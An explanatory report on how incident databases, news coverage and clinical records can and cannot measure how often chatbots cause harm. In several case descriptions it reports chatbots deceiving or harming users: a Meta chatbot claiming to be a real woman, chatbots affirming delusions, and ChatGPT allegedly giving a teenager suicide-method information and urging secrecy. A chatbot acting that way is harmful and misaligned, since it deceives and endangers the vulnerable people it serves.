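# Estimating how often chatbots cause harm, and how badly, from incident records

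## What would it mean to measure how often chatbots cause harm?

A chatbot is a computer program that holds a conversation in ordinary language. Since ChatGPT launched in 2022, chatbots built on large language models (systems that learn from vast amounts of text to produce plausible replies) have gained more than a billion users, who use them for facts, homework help, medical advice and company. Over the same period, families, journalists, doctors and police have linked chatbots to many psychotic episodes and to dozens of deaths, including suicides, drug overdoses and killings.

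There is no agreed figure for how often chatbots cause harm. Dozens of deaths among a billion users could mean that the harm is very rare, or that it is common and mostly goes unnoticed. Some of the people who died might have died even without a chatbot. To choose between these readings, we need to define some terms and establish what a list of known cases measures.

### Three harms and an outcome

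A *false answer*, which engineers call a hallucination, is an untrue or invented statement that a chatbot presents as fact, such as a wrong dose for a medicine. *Manipulation* is influencing a person by deceiving them or exploiting a weakness instead of giving reasons. In March 2025 a 76-year-old man in New Jersey died after a fall on his way to meet "Big sis Billie", a Meta chatbot that had repeatedly assured him it was a real woman. He had begun having episodes of confusion earlier that year. *Self-harm encouragement* is chatbot output that validates, assists or fails to discourage suicide or self-injury. The definition includes omissions, so a bland reply to a suicidal message can qualify.

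All three terms describe a chatbot's output, whereas *AI-associated psychosis* refers to psychotic symptoms that begin or worsen in a person in connection with chatbot use. Psychosis is a serious distortion of a person's sense of reality, mainly through delusions (fixed false beliefs) or hallucinations (perceptions without an external stimulus, unrelated to the engineers' sense of the word). The review *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)* points out that "AI psychosis" is not a formal diagnosis. The term also does not imply that a chatbot caused the symptoms.

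Psychosis overlaps with the other three harms, which are false answers, manipulation and self-harm encouragement. *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* (Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues, 2026) proposes that flattery and false answers both feed delusions in vulnerable users. *Characterizing the spiral* (Augustin, Pollak and Morrin, 2026) retells a case from earlier literature in which a chatbot allegedly assured a user that, if he truly believed he could fly, he would not fall from the top of a 19-story building. The statement is false, it plays on a disturbed belief, and acting on it could kill him. A tally with a separate column for each harm could therefore count this event four times.

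### Counts, rates and severity in an invented example

Suppose a chatbot has one million users over a year, and its replies cause 200 harms. Most are modest, such as a lost deposit or a week of needless worry. Sixty are new delusions, and two are deaths. Volunteers compile a public list of harms from news reports. The list includes ten of the 200, including both deaths.

An *incident* is one event in which somebody alleges or finds that a chatbot contributed to harm. A *report* is one document about an incident, such as an article, a legal complaint or a clinical note. The ten incidents on the list might have produced 45 reports, 30 of them about a single death. In a real public collection, the AI Incident Database, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) counted 1,200 incidents and 5,300 reports in October 2025 (*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*). The average was 4.4 reports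 per incident, but their figures work out at 7.5 for self-driving cars and 3.8 for deepfakes, so counting reports would overstate the harms that journalists like to write about.

The opposite mistake also occurs, when one entry covers many events. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs an automated news monitor. One of its entries, *AI Chatbots Linked to Psychosis, Suicides, and Mental Health Crises* (2025), summarises dozens of cases. For *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (2026), Mengesha, Owen and colleagues searched the monitor for American cases of chatbots and self-harm and found eight entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general summaries, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

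In the example, ten is a *count*, and the *harm rate* is 200 per million users per year. A harm rate divides the number of harms by *exposure*, the amount of use the count covers. Exposure can also be measured in user-weeks, conversations or messages. If each user holds 100 conversations a year, the same rate is two per million conversations, which sounds far milder even though the facts are the same.

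A lasting condition such as a delusion can also be measured by its incidence and prevalence. *Incidence* is the number of new cases in a period, here 60 per million users per year. *Prevalence* is the share of people who have the condition at or during a given time. If 300 per million users already had delusions on 1 January and 40 recovered during the year, the 60 new cases would bring prevalence to 320 per million. OpenAI has reported that 0.07% of the users active in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania. That is a weekly prevalence of signs, and multiplying it by 52 to get a yearly total would count many of the same people repeatedly.

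*Severity*, finally, is how bad an outcome was, from passing distress or a small loss to death, and it must be judged separately from frequency. In the example, deaths make up 1% of the harms (two of 200) but 20% of the list (two of ten), because both deaths made the news while only eight of the other 198 harms did. Someone who knew only the list would think harm was much rarer, and typically much worse, than it is.

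### What a recorded count is made of

One identity ties these quantities together:

**recorded incidents = exposure × harm rate × recording probability**

*Recording probability* is the chance that an actual harm ends up in a given record. In the example, 1,000,000 users × 200 harms per million × 5% gives the ten incidents on the list. The identity assumes, for now, that every listed incident is a harm the chatbot caused. Mengesha et al. and Abraham et al. both name these three factors as the reason raw counts mislead.

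Suppose that next year the list contains 20 incidents instead of ten. The table gives four ways in which that could come about.

| What changed | Users | Harms per million users | Recording probability | Actual harms | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting year | 1 million | 200 | 5% | 200 | 10 |
| Twice as many users | 2 million | 200 | 5% | 400 | 20 |
| Chatbot twice as harmful | 1 million | 400 | 5% | 200 × 2 = 400 | 20 |
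| Twice the news coverage | 1 million | 200 | 10% | 200 | 20 |
| Four times the users, chatbot half as harmful | 4 million | 100 | 5% | 400 | 20 |

The list looks the same in all four cases. When only coverage grows, no more people have been harmed than before. In the bottom row, the product has become safer for each user but harms twice as many people. A regulator would want to respond differently to each case.

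A recording probability of 5% can result from moderate losses at each stage of reporting. Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that a case must pass. Someone must be able to detect the harm, recognise AI as a cause, create a record that survives, and pass it to someone who reports it. The database must then pick up the report, and the event must fit the database's definition of an incident. If 60% of the cases that reach each filter pass it, the recording probability is 0.6⁶, or just under 5%.

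The filters also exclude some kinds of harm more than others. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), an analysis of 1,331 AI incidents involving children, warns that public records favour acute and legally visible events, whereas dependency and subtle persuasion rarely produce a single event that anyone could report. A suicide leaves a death certificate and often a chat log, but a person whom a chatbot has slowly talked into a bad decision may never notice. Records would therefore probably contain more cases of self-harm encouragement than of manipulation, even if manipulation were more common.

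The chance that an incident gets recorded also changes over time. *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026) reports that the AI Incident Database's yearly total grew by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024. Daniel Atherton, an editor of the database, told Booth that the rise partly reflects closer media scrutiny. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI, suggests that each incident may attract less coverage as AI becomes routine, which would have the opposite effect. Nobody knows which effect is larger in a given year.

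Mengesha and colleagues tried to put numbers on the factors for one real harm. They considered conversations in which American users sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and asked in how many of them a chatbot encouraged such thoughts or failed to discourage them. Working from OpenAI's published percentages and public figures on use, they arrived at these estimates:

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
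|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations seeking support (exposure) | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Conversations with a bad reply (harm) | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Bad replies per conversation (harm rate) | 60% | 33% | × 0.56 |
| Individual cases in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 6 | × 3 |

Recorded cases and exposure both tripled while the estimated harm rate fell by almost half, so on these figures growing use alone doesn't explain the rise in cases. For the identity to balance, recording probability must have risen about 1.8 times (3 × 0.56 × 1.8 ≈ 3). That figure is rough, partly because the database cases are mostly people who died or hurt themselves, while the harm rate counts bad replies. The 1.8 therefore also includes any change in how often a bad reply leads to injury. There are also only six cases, and the calculation uses OpenAI's percentages for every other company. Mengesha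 and colleagues give a weight of only 59% to their conclusion that use grew while harm per conversation fell. The gap in scale is harder to attribute to these weaknesses. Even with safety tests and general summaries included, the database held 12 matching entries for 2025, against an estimated four million bad replies.

### Occurrence, involvement and causation

The phrase "chatbots cause harm" bundles together three questions. Did the bad outcome occur? Was a chatbot involved? Did the chatbot make the difference?

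The case of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old American who died by suicide in April 2025, shows how much the answers can differ. Nobody disputes that he had confided in ChatGPT for months, but there is disagreement over whether it caused his death. His parents, who sued OpenAI, allege that the chatbot gave him information on suicide methods and urged him to keep his thoughts from his family. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that his suicidal thoughts began years before he used it. Settling the dispute would require knowing the *counterfactual*, meaning what would have happened to him without the chatbot, or with one that answered differently. These two comparisons can give different results. For example, a boy who would have died without any chatbot might have lived with one whose replies led an adult to step in.

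Public accounts often treat harm that followed or was linked to chatbot use as harm the chatbot caused. OECD's *California Teen Dies After ChatGPT Provides Drug Advice* (2026) explains the monitor's decision to list an overdose by noting that the death came after the conversations, and concludes in the same sentence that the chatbot's output caused it. The headline of Dupré's *The AI Chatbots That Tech Companies Are Aggressively Pushing* (2026) describes chatbots as "causing" serious psychological harms, while the article describes heavy use as "linked to" them.

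Clinical evidence allows finer distinctions between illness, chatbot use and harm. *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting* describes a search of records at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee that found 73 patients with psychosis whose notes mentioned AI. For 28 of them, the notes documented no chatbot use, and AI was only a subject of their delusions. Another 17 had used chatbots in a neutral way. Raters judged the remaining 28 to have AI psychosis. In 18 of these cases, they classed the chatbot as an "amplifier", which worsens an existing condition, rather than a "catalyst", which sets off psychosis in someone with no history of it. The same search therefore yields 73 cases of illness, 45 with documented chatbot use and 28 in which the use looked harmful. The notes cannot show how many of those last 28 patients would have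 become just as ill without chatbots.

A researcher who helped devise these categories said in an interview for Harvard's *what to make of ai psychosis* (2026) that the catalyst role is "very hard to prove, especially just from media reports". Other causes are often present too. The patient in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* had a drug-induced illness, and the chatbot agreed with the delusions that came with it.

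Suppose that 120 of the invented chatbot's million users die by suicide during the year, that 30 of them had discussed suicide with it, and that two would have lived had it replied differently. Occurrence is then 120, involvement 30 and causation two. If newspapers link six of the 30 deaths to the chatbot, including those two, the list grows from ten entries to 14, of which ten are harms that the chatbot caused. The *positive predictive value*, the share of flagged cases that are true cases, is 71% for the whole list and 33% for the deaths. Before applying the identity, one has to multiply the recorded count by its positive predictive value. Here, 71% of 14 entries gives the ten true cases.

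### What each kind of record leaves unknown

News articles, and the public databases that people and software compile from them, provide only the recorded count. Exposure, harm rate and recording probability must come from other sources. Lawsuits don't provide these three factors either. Tech Justice Law (2026), an American legal organisation, announced three new suits against OpenAI in October 2026 with detailed allegations, but nobody can tell from them how many people with similar experiences never sued. Clinical case reports add a diagnosis and a medical history for one or a few patients, but none of the three factors. Hospital records cover a known number of patients, but they seldom show how much those patients used chatbots, and they include a case only if a clinician asked about chatbots and wrote down the answer. Exposure and recording probability are therefore unknown, and so is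 the harm rate. Companies know the exposure exactly and can measure how often worrying conversations occur, but they rarely learn what happened to the user afterwards, so they don't know the rate of actual harm or the share of cases that their detection software misses. Surveys can ask a known number of people about both use and harm, but their recording probability is uncertain because respondents forget or conceal things, people who have been deceived may not know it, and people who have died can't be surveyed.

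## Who records chatbot incidents, and which ones do they miss?

Most public counts of chatbot incidents start from news articles. Several trackers turn those articles into entries, but each uses its own rules, which explains much of the difference between their totals.

### How the trackers work

Anyone can send the AI Incident Database a document about a suspected incident. Most contributors send news articles, and some send legal filings, academic papers or social media posts. Editors decide whether the document describes a new incident or adds a report to an existing one. An allegation of harm or near harm is enough for an entry. According to Mengesha and colleagues, most contributors come across an article and pass it on, though some run keyword searches. By spring 2026 the database had received 5,866 submissions, and 123 named people had sent 4,932 of them. Its contents therefore depend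 heavily on what a small group of people reads.

The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* uses language models to sort news coverage into incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly lead to harm) and unrelated news. A news service supplies the articles, already grouped by event, and the models also write each entry's summary and the reasons for its label. This method catches far more events than volunteers can, but its scope is broad. Of the ten entries dated 10 November 2026, four were hazards, including a forecast that Germany would lose 800,000 jobs to AI over 15 years. The other six were incidents, including job cuts at the airline Qantas. None of the ten was about a conversation that harmed a chatbot's user.

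| Tracker | What the figure counts | Figure | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Incidents | 1,460 | Spring 2026 |
| AI Incident Database | Submitted documents | 5,866 | Spring 2026 |
| OECD monitor | Incidents | 9,218 | Spring 2026 |
| OECD monitor | Incidents and hazards | 14,530 | Spring 2026 |
| OECD monitor | Incidents and hazards | about 18,935 | November 2026 |

In mid-November 2026, the newest entry on the front page of the AI Incident Database was number 1828. The numbering has few gaps, so the database probably held about 1,800 incidents. The OECD's total is ten times as large, but it includes hazards as well as incidents. If incidents still made up 63% of that total, as they did in spring, the OECD had recorded about 12,000 of them.

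Published accounts often confuse reports with incidents. Booth, for example, writes that "reports of AI-related incidents" rose by 50% a year, although the figure appears to count incidents. All these totals also cover every kind of AI, including robotaxis and tools for faking videos.

Three other projects are smaller than the two main ones or depend on them. The AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) repository indexes similar public reports. It also includes controversies, so not all of its entries are incidents in the sense used here.

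In January 2026, MIT FutureTech, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, released a tool that uses a language model to read the news reports attached to each entry in the AI Incident Database and assign a type of harm and a severity. The tool adds no incidents, so it misses whatever the database misses. Booth reports that the tool showed a rise in 2025 in the category that includes chatbot-related delusions, while misinformation and discrimination fell. The researchers had not yet fully validated the classifications.

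The Human Line Project, a support group that Etienne Brisson founded in Canada in 2025 after a relative's mental health crisis, gathers accounts directly from users and their families. Cases can reach it without news coverage, so it is more likely to hear of delusions that ended without a death or a lawsuit. But it counts a case only if someone blames the chatbot, finds the group and comes forward, and the number of people who could have done so is unknown.

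### From a death to a database entry

Adam Raine's death entered the AI Incident Database by the usual route, through news coverage. He began using ChatGPT in late 2024, allegedly began discussing suicidal thoughts with it in January 2025, and died on 11 April. The press took up the case in late August, when his parents sued OpenAI and filed his chat logs with the court. The New York Times' *A Teen Was Suicidal. ChatGPT Was the Friend He Confided In* (2025) and BBC's *Parents of teenager who took his own life sue OpenAI* (2025) are both filed as reports under Incident 1192, *16-Year-Old Allegedly Received Suicide Method Guidance from ChatGPT Before Death*. The database's editors attach "allegedly" or "reportedly" to nearly every claim in the entry and use the day of his death as the incident date. The entry had six reports at one point and nine by November 2026.

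The OECD's software recorded the same death in *Parents Sue OpenAI After ChatGPT Allegedly Contributes to Teen's Suicide* (2025), which is dated 27 August, when the lawsuit was in the news. A monthly chart would therefore show the death in April using one tracker's dates and in August using the other's.

The gap between an event and its record can be much longer. OECD's *AI Chatbot Encourages Suicide, Prompting Parental Outcry Over Online Safety* (March 2026) concerns a 14-year-old boy who had used a Character.AI chatbot. The description fits Sewell Setzer III, who died in Florida in February 2024. If the entry is about him, it is two years late and may well repeat an older one. The OECD's monitor groups only articles that appear within four days of each other, so a lawsuit, a hearing and a settlement can each produce a new "incident" about one death. The summary also drops "allegedly" and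 presents the chatbot's encouragement of suicide as fact.

Some entries in both the AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor cover many people. The AI Incident Database has a single entry for "large-scale mental health crises" associated with ChatGPT. When Mengesha and colleagues tried to count the harms in the database's 12 matching self-harm entries for 2025, they got a range of 10,014 to 110,025. Almost all of these harms came from two general entries, one of them based on OpenAI's own statement about how many users show signs of suicidal thinking. Depending on what is counted, the database can therefore give six individual cases, 12 entries or as many as 110,000 harms for the same year.

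### Which harms get through

The table applies Mengesha and colleagues' six filters to Adam Raine's death and to an invented case in which a companion chatbot gradually persuades a widower to drop his friends and pay for increasingly expensive subscriptions.

| Filter | Adam Raine's death | The invented widower |
|---|---|---|
| Detection: can anyone see the harm? | A death is unmistakable | He feels less lonely, and nobody sees a problem |
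| Attribution: does anyone connect it to AI? | His chat logs contain months of talk about suicide | His friends blame grief |
| Recording: does a record exist and survive? | The logs survived | The chats exist, but only he can read them |
| Disclosure: does the record reach someone who reports it? | His parents sued | He is embarrassed and tells no one |
| Capture: does the tracker pick it up? | Major English-language media covered the lawsuit | There is no article to find |
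| Scope: does it fit the definition? | Yes | Perhaps, but the harm has no clear date or event |

The harms most likely to be recorded are sudden, dramatic and clearly connected to AI, with a well-resourced, English-speaking victim or family willing to speak up. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of an American chatbot whose shocking reply goes viral and draws a company statement. Slow or diffuse harms to people in remote or marginalised groups are rarely recorded. A case that is hard to detect is usually also hard to attribute and document, which makes it even less likely to be recorded.

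False answers reach incident records mainly where someone is paid to check them. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, sorts the 148 incidents that the AI Incident Database added from May to July 2026 into themes. One theme covers 19 incidents involving errors in legal and other formal records. At least nine of those concern invented citations or quotations in court documents, which judges and opposing lawyers have good reason to look up, whereas nobody routinely checks what a chatbot tells someone at home about a medicine.

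Novelty helps too. Report counts in two of the database's listings, AI Incident Database's *ChatGPT users* and AI Incident Database's *Chatbot developers*, bear little relation to how bad the outcome was:

| Incident as alleged or reported | Reports |
|---|---|
| School shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada; OpenAI had banned the suspect's account but not told police | 45 |
| Adam Raine's suicide | 9 |
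| Suicide of a 15-year-old boy in Lebanon | 6 |
| Teenage hiker needs a helicopter rescue after following Claude's directions | 5 |
| Couple stranded in Japan after ChatGPT gives the wrong hours for a cable car | 3 |
| Man with bipolar disorder survives an overdose after ChatGPT endorses his religious delusions | 1 |
| Fatal fall of the man on his way to meet "Big sis Billie" | 1 |

The incident involving the stranded couple has three times as many reports as either the overdose or the fatal fall. These numbers depend on what contributors submitted, so they are a poor measure even of press coverage.

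Which incidents get recorded also depends on language and on individual effort. Atherton, who edits the database, noticed faked videos around an election in Kosovo and searched back through the local press. At least 15 of the 148 new incidents came from that country, which has fewer than two million people. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs. The search also suggests that the database may be missing many incidents in countries where no editor has looked. Similar searches for chatbot harms in, say, Indonesian or Portuguese might find many more cases.

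### What the editors cannot find out

Even a well-documented case can raise questions that an editor has no good way to answer. In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) describe the difficulties they had in cataloguing more than 750 incidents.

Many chatbot harms have no clear beginning or end, and months of conversation fit badly into a form with one date field. A widely used chatbot can also fail thousands of people in nearly the same way, and an editor must decide whether to count that as one incident or thousands. The AI Incident Database lets editors file an incident as a "variant" under the first one reported if both have the same causes, harms and AI system. Its editors have nevertheless given separate numbers to several suicides that families link to ChatGPT. They are more likely to group routine false answers as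 variants, so the number of entries may understate common harms more than rare ones.

Harm to society as a whole is even harder to record, since it may not be visible in any single person. The editors include such cases but concede they are perhaps the hardest to analyse and compare.

Paeth and colleagues also distinguish between unavailable and unattainable facts. If OpenAI holds a chat log that an editor can't see, the log is unavailable to the editor, but a court or a reporting law could change that. If the log no longer exists, it is unattainable under any rule. They also class causation as unattainable, because it depends on what would have happened without the AI system. They conclude that even mandatory reporting would leave gaps.

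The database's main editing process doesn't mark how certain each fact is. A separate classification scheme labels technical causes as "known" or "potential", but in 2024 it covered only 188 of the more than 750 incidents. Otherwise, readers have to judge certainty from the wording of each entry. One 2026 entry is about a teenager in Argentina who allegedly discussed a planned school shooting with ChatGPT. According to the entry, public reporting does not establish what ChatGPT answered or whether it helped. The case still counts as one incident, the same as Adam Raine's death.

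An incident database gives a lower bound on the harms that chatbots caused only if the cases it misses outnumber its duplicates and mistaken attributions. Mengesha and colleagues make a common defence of the databases, arguing that so much harm goes unreported that even a database that counts some incidents twice is a reasonable lower bound. That is plausible for alleged incidents. For harms that chatbots caused, it depends on the type of harm. Missed cases probably outnumber duplicates and mistaken attributions for false answers, because so many people use chatbots and so few of the errors make the news. This is less certain for suicides, because a death linked to a chatbot is much more likely to attract attention and its cause is often disputed.

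### When articles are counted as cases

Researchers sometimes search the news themselves instead of using the databases. For *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots*, Chung, Bernier and Hudon (2026) searched Google News for English terms such as "AI chatbot psychosis", screened the first 100 results for each query and kept articles in English or French about specific cases. This left 71 articles about 36 cases. Two people coded each article for the outcome, the evidence and its language about causes.

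Of the 61 articles with a coded outcome, 35 described a death by suicide and 12 a psychiatric hospitalisation. The main evidence was chat logs or screenshots in 34 of 61 articles and a police or medical document in one. Four of the 71 articles explicitly mentioned another possible explanation, and 38 gave no information on the person's history of mental illness. Someone who builds a database from such articles can seldom confirm a diagnosis or judge the chatbot's role.

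The paper's abstract presents the first result as "35/61, 57.4% cases". But there were only 36 cases, so the 61 must be articles, and the methods section confirms that the researchers analysed media reports. The difference matters because a death that ten newspapers cover counts ten times. An invented breakdown that matches the published totals shows how large the effect could be:

| | Articles | Cases |
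|---|---|---|
| Five suicides with six articles each | 30 | 5 |
| Five suicides with one article each | 5 | 5 |
| 26 other outcomes with one article each | 26 | 26 |
| Total | 61 | 36 |
| Share that are suicides | 35/61 = 57% | 10/36 = 28% |

The true share by case could be higher or lower than 28%, but it is below 57% if newspapers returned to the suicides more often than to the other cases, as seems likely. Chung and colleagues gave every case an identifier and published their data, so anyone could recount by case.

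Several articles can cover the same case, which also affects their finding on age. Outcomes were fatal in 19 of 21 articles about minors, against 17 of 35 about adults. Of those 19 articles, eight concerned Character.AI and 11 concerned ChatGPT. The published tables don't show how many children these articles describe, and it could be as few as two, one for each product. The tables can't support a claim that chatbot incidents are deadlier for children, and the authors caution that their figures describe media coverage, not risk.

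Although they searched for articles from November 2022 onwards, all the articles they included appeared between September 2025 and January 2026. Lawsuits were a large part of the coverage then, and 42 of the 45 articles with information on legal action mentioned one. A family that sues gives journalists named people, documents and a reason to publish that week, which they don't get from someone who recovers from a delusion and goes back to work.

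### A larger collection, with the same gaps

*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (October 2026) is a much bigger study, covering 1,331 incidents in which AI harmed a child or could have. It depends on the trackers for all of these incidents, with 1,143 from the OECD monitor, 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from the AI Incident Database. This means 86% of the collection began with the OECD's automated sorting. The researchers removed duplicates but acknowledge that related events may still appear separately.

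The team assigned each incident one type of harm to the individual child, where the reports allowed it, and one main failure. The most common harms were to dignity and identity (475 incidents), mostly sexualised images and sexual exploitation. Psychological harms followed (409), including 79 cases of addiction or compulsive use and 69 of self-harm. The most common failure was in how people deployed or governed a system (779 incidents), followed by deliberate misuse (297) and technical faults in the AI (196, including 47 false answers). In 146 incidents, the main failure was that people relied too heavily on a system or that its design made it seem misleadingly human.

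The authors conclude that testing models alone can't anticipate most of the documented harms to children. That may be right, but the proportions are weak evidence for it. News stories usually make clear that a product was unsuitable for a 13-year-old but seldom explain what went wrong inside the model, so coders will find the first kind of failure more easily.

The coders also disagreed fairly often. On a sample of 150 incidents, their agreement on failures was 0.67 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Agreement on types of harm was somewhat higher, at 0.73. By convention, scores between 0.67 and 0.80 support only tentative conclusions, and the authors call their findings on failures provisional.

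The researchers classed the 2024 Character.AI death as physical harm, under "loss of life", so a count of chatbot-related suicides based on their 69 self-harm cases would miss one of the best-known. The collection also includes recommendation systems, faked images and robotaxis, so none of its totals counts chatbot incidents alone.

None of the 1,331 incidents was coded as desensitisation in children or erosion of trust in public information, although the codebook had categories for both. Incident records may miss these harms, which build up gradually, as dependency and subtle persuasion do. The data also contain no child's own account, according to the paper, because every entry comes from a journalist, litigant, regulator or company.

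### Why the totals keep rising

The AI Incident Database is growing faster, from 36 new incident numbers a month to about 60. Atherton counted 108 for November 2025 to January 2026 and, in the next roundup, 109 for February to April. There were 148 for May to July and at least 210 between August and mid-November. The OECD monitor grew from about 17,629 entries in mid-September, by the OECD's count, to 18,935 on 10 November, or 23 a day.

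Part of the growth must come from more people using chatbots. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that the number of Americans who use a chatbot in a given week rose from 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025.

Another part of the increase comes from more attention, both from journalists and from the trackers' own editors. Without the 15 incidents from Kosovo, the May to July total would have been 133. The OECD says on its website that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. But that share depends on how much journalists write about AI investment, elections and jobs, so it could fall even if chatbots harmed more people per conversation.

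We can't tell from these totals whether chatbots have also become more harmful, partly because few of the entries concern them. Only 11 of the 148 incidents from May to July are filed under chatbots and interpersonal, self-harm or violence risks, compared with 27 under scams and impersonation.

The dates of those 11 incidents make the trend even harder to interpret. One happened in 2024, eight in 2025 and two in 2026. Only one happened within the three months in question, and its title describes an AI-generated video, not a conversation with a chatbot. Several of the others entered the record because someone sued about a year later. Sorting incidents by the date of harm would put them in the right year, but the most recent months would always look too safe. Some of the people whom chatbots harmed in the summer of 2026, for example, will not appear in any database until 2027 or later.

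## Can incident counts be corrected into reliable rates?

Delay, growing use and publicity all distort the trackers' totals. Statisticians have methods for correcting each distortion and for estimating how many cases a list has missed. But every method needs some information from outside the list, and most of that information is missing for chatbots.

### A test on self-driving cars

To test a correction, researchers need a harm whose true frequency they can learn from another source. Collisions involving self-driving cars in California nearly meet this need, because state law requires every company testing the cars on public roads to report each collision within ten days and its total mileage once a year. Abraham and colleagues compared these collision reports with the self-driving incidents in the AI Incident Database.

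The method has three steps. The first corrects for reporting delay. For example, if only half of a month's incidents usually reach the database within four months, three incidents recorded by then become an estimate of six. The second step divides the count by exposure, here miles driven. The third uses Google searches to estimate how much of a rise comes from public attention, and removes that part. A set of rules then sorts each month into one of six phases, such as "rare occurrence", "rapid expansion" or "endemic and unmitigated", based on the series' level and recent trend.

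The database's monthly counts barely followed the collisions. The correlation between them was 0.123, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Shifting the database by two months to allow for late news raised the correlation to 0.199, which was still not significantly different from zero. The phases agreed in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was therefore (15.3 − 9.7) / (100 − 9.7) = 0.062.

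The two records can differ widely. In October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi reportedly struck a pedestrian and dragged the person 20 feet. Cruise suspended its service, and its collisions fell from between six and eight a month to almost none. But self-driving incidents in the AI Incident Database rose slightly after the suspension, which the researchers attribute to a surge in media coverage.

Some weaknesses of the comparison make the database look worse than it is. The collision reports cover test vehicles in California, while the database's 75 self-driving incidents come from several places and include Tesla cars under human supervision, allegations about how Tesla described its software, and a navigation app's directions during a wildfire. Counts of such different things need not rise and fall together. The paper also gives the overlap as January 2019 to February 2025, which is 74 months,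 but reports results for 85. It doesn't explain the other 11 months, so their effect on the results is unknown.

The two sources also disagreed on phases partly because the database had so few incidents. It had none in 46 of the 85 months, and the label for such months is "no evidenced occurrence". The collision data never received that label, so those 46 months could not match. The sources agreed in 13 of the other 39 months, compared with about eight expected by chance. The database never had more than four incidents in a month, so random variation would have kept the correlation low even if every collision had been equally likely to make the news.

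The test also left out much of the method. Mileage data covered only four years, and the researchers made no media adjustment for cars because, they argued, surges in coverage are short and don't bias the counts. The Cruise episode suggests otherwise. Even so, a news-based count missed large changes in a harm that leaves damaged cars and police reports. Chatbot harms are harder to see, so there is little reason to expect news-based counts to track them better.

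Dividing incidents by mileage gave a rate that looks more reliable than it is. From December 2020 to November 2024, the database listed 39 incidents, and companies drove 23.4 million autonomous miles in California, which gives 1.67 incidents per million miles. American drivers have about 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles. But Abraham and colleagues point out that some of the 39 incidents happened outside California, and some were software faults or near misses that police would never record. Dividing worldwide deaths linked to chatbots by the number of American users would be the same kind of mistake.

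### Expert judgement and the deepfake case

Abraham and colleagues conclude that formulas can't turn database entries into a measure of risk, but that a panel of experts could still judge which phase a harm has reached. They tried this on self-driving cars, using only the database and general knowledge of the industry. They removed the Tesla incidents, concentrated on California and assumed that companies rarely make their cars more dangerous, so that incidents would rise and fall with the miles driven. They picked out three turning points from the entries: Waymo's first incident in February 2016, Cruise's arrival in June 2022 and its exit in October 2023. They report that these events account for two of the most important breaks in the statistical series.

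But they already knew what the mandatory records contained, so the exercise can't show how well a panel would do without them. The assumption about safety is also a problem, because a harm rate should detect changes in safety. The paper acknowledges that its reasoning identifies changes in how many cars are on the road, not in the risk per mile. Chatbot companies replace their models often, and a new version may answer a suicidal user worse than the old one did.

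Their second case is deepfakes, which are convincing fake images, audio or video. There is no mandatory record of deepfake incidents, so this case is closer to that of chatbots. The researchers used 296 incidents from March 2017 to September 2025. To estimate exposure, they counted the stars (a kind of bookmark) that users of the code-sharing site GitHub had given to eight deepfake programs, halving each star's weight every 24 months. They used Google searches for "deepfake" as a proxy for media attention. After both adjustments, the series jumped in March 2022 and stayed high for 43 months, while the raw counts surged only in 2023.

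The researchers varied their settings, found a lasting jump each time and concluded that the signal is robust enough to inform experts. But every check used the same incidents and measured exposure by GitHub stars, so their agreement doesn't show that deepfakes became more harmful relative to their use. The date of the jump also changed, moving to September 2021 in one check. And the researchers did not use the setting that best fitted the incident counts, because it left too little variation for their software to detect breaks.

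The adjusted rate depends heavily on the denominator, as a finer breakdown of the same data shows. From February to September 2025 there were 13.2 incidents a month, more than in any earlier period, yet the adjusted level was close to the long-run average because the star count used as the denominator had grown so much. The paper does not settle whether deepfakes had become safer relative to use or the star count had simply grown faster than the number of incidents. An index of chatbot harm would raise the same question if it relied on a stand-in for use, such as app downloads.

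### Comparing reports with reports

Drug regulators have long worked with reports that lack a denominator. Doctors and patients report suspected side effects, but the database doesn't show how many people took the drug without trouble. One common response is to compare reports with other reports, without accounting for exposure. The *proportional reporting ratio*, for example, is the share of a product's reports that concern a particular harm, divided by the same share for other products.

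The table applies it to invented figures for chatbots. Each report here describes one person's case, as a drug report normally does.

| | Chatbot A | Other chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| All reports | 100 | 200 |
| Reports of self-harm | 30 | 20 |
| Share about self-harm | 30% | 10% |
| Users (unknown to the regulator) | 10 million | 2 million |
| Self-harm reports per million users | 3 | 10 |

The proportional reporting ratio is 30% / 10% = 3, so self-harm makes up three times as large a share of chatbot A's reports as it does of the others'. But chatbot A has five times as many users, so it has fewer self-harm reports per user than the others. The ratio can also rise when nothing about self-harm has changed. If chatbot A's developer fixes a fault and the 70 reports about other harms fall to 20, self-harm accounts for 30 of 50 reports, or 60%, and the ratio doubles to 6 even though the product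 has improved.

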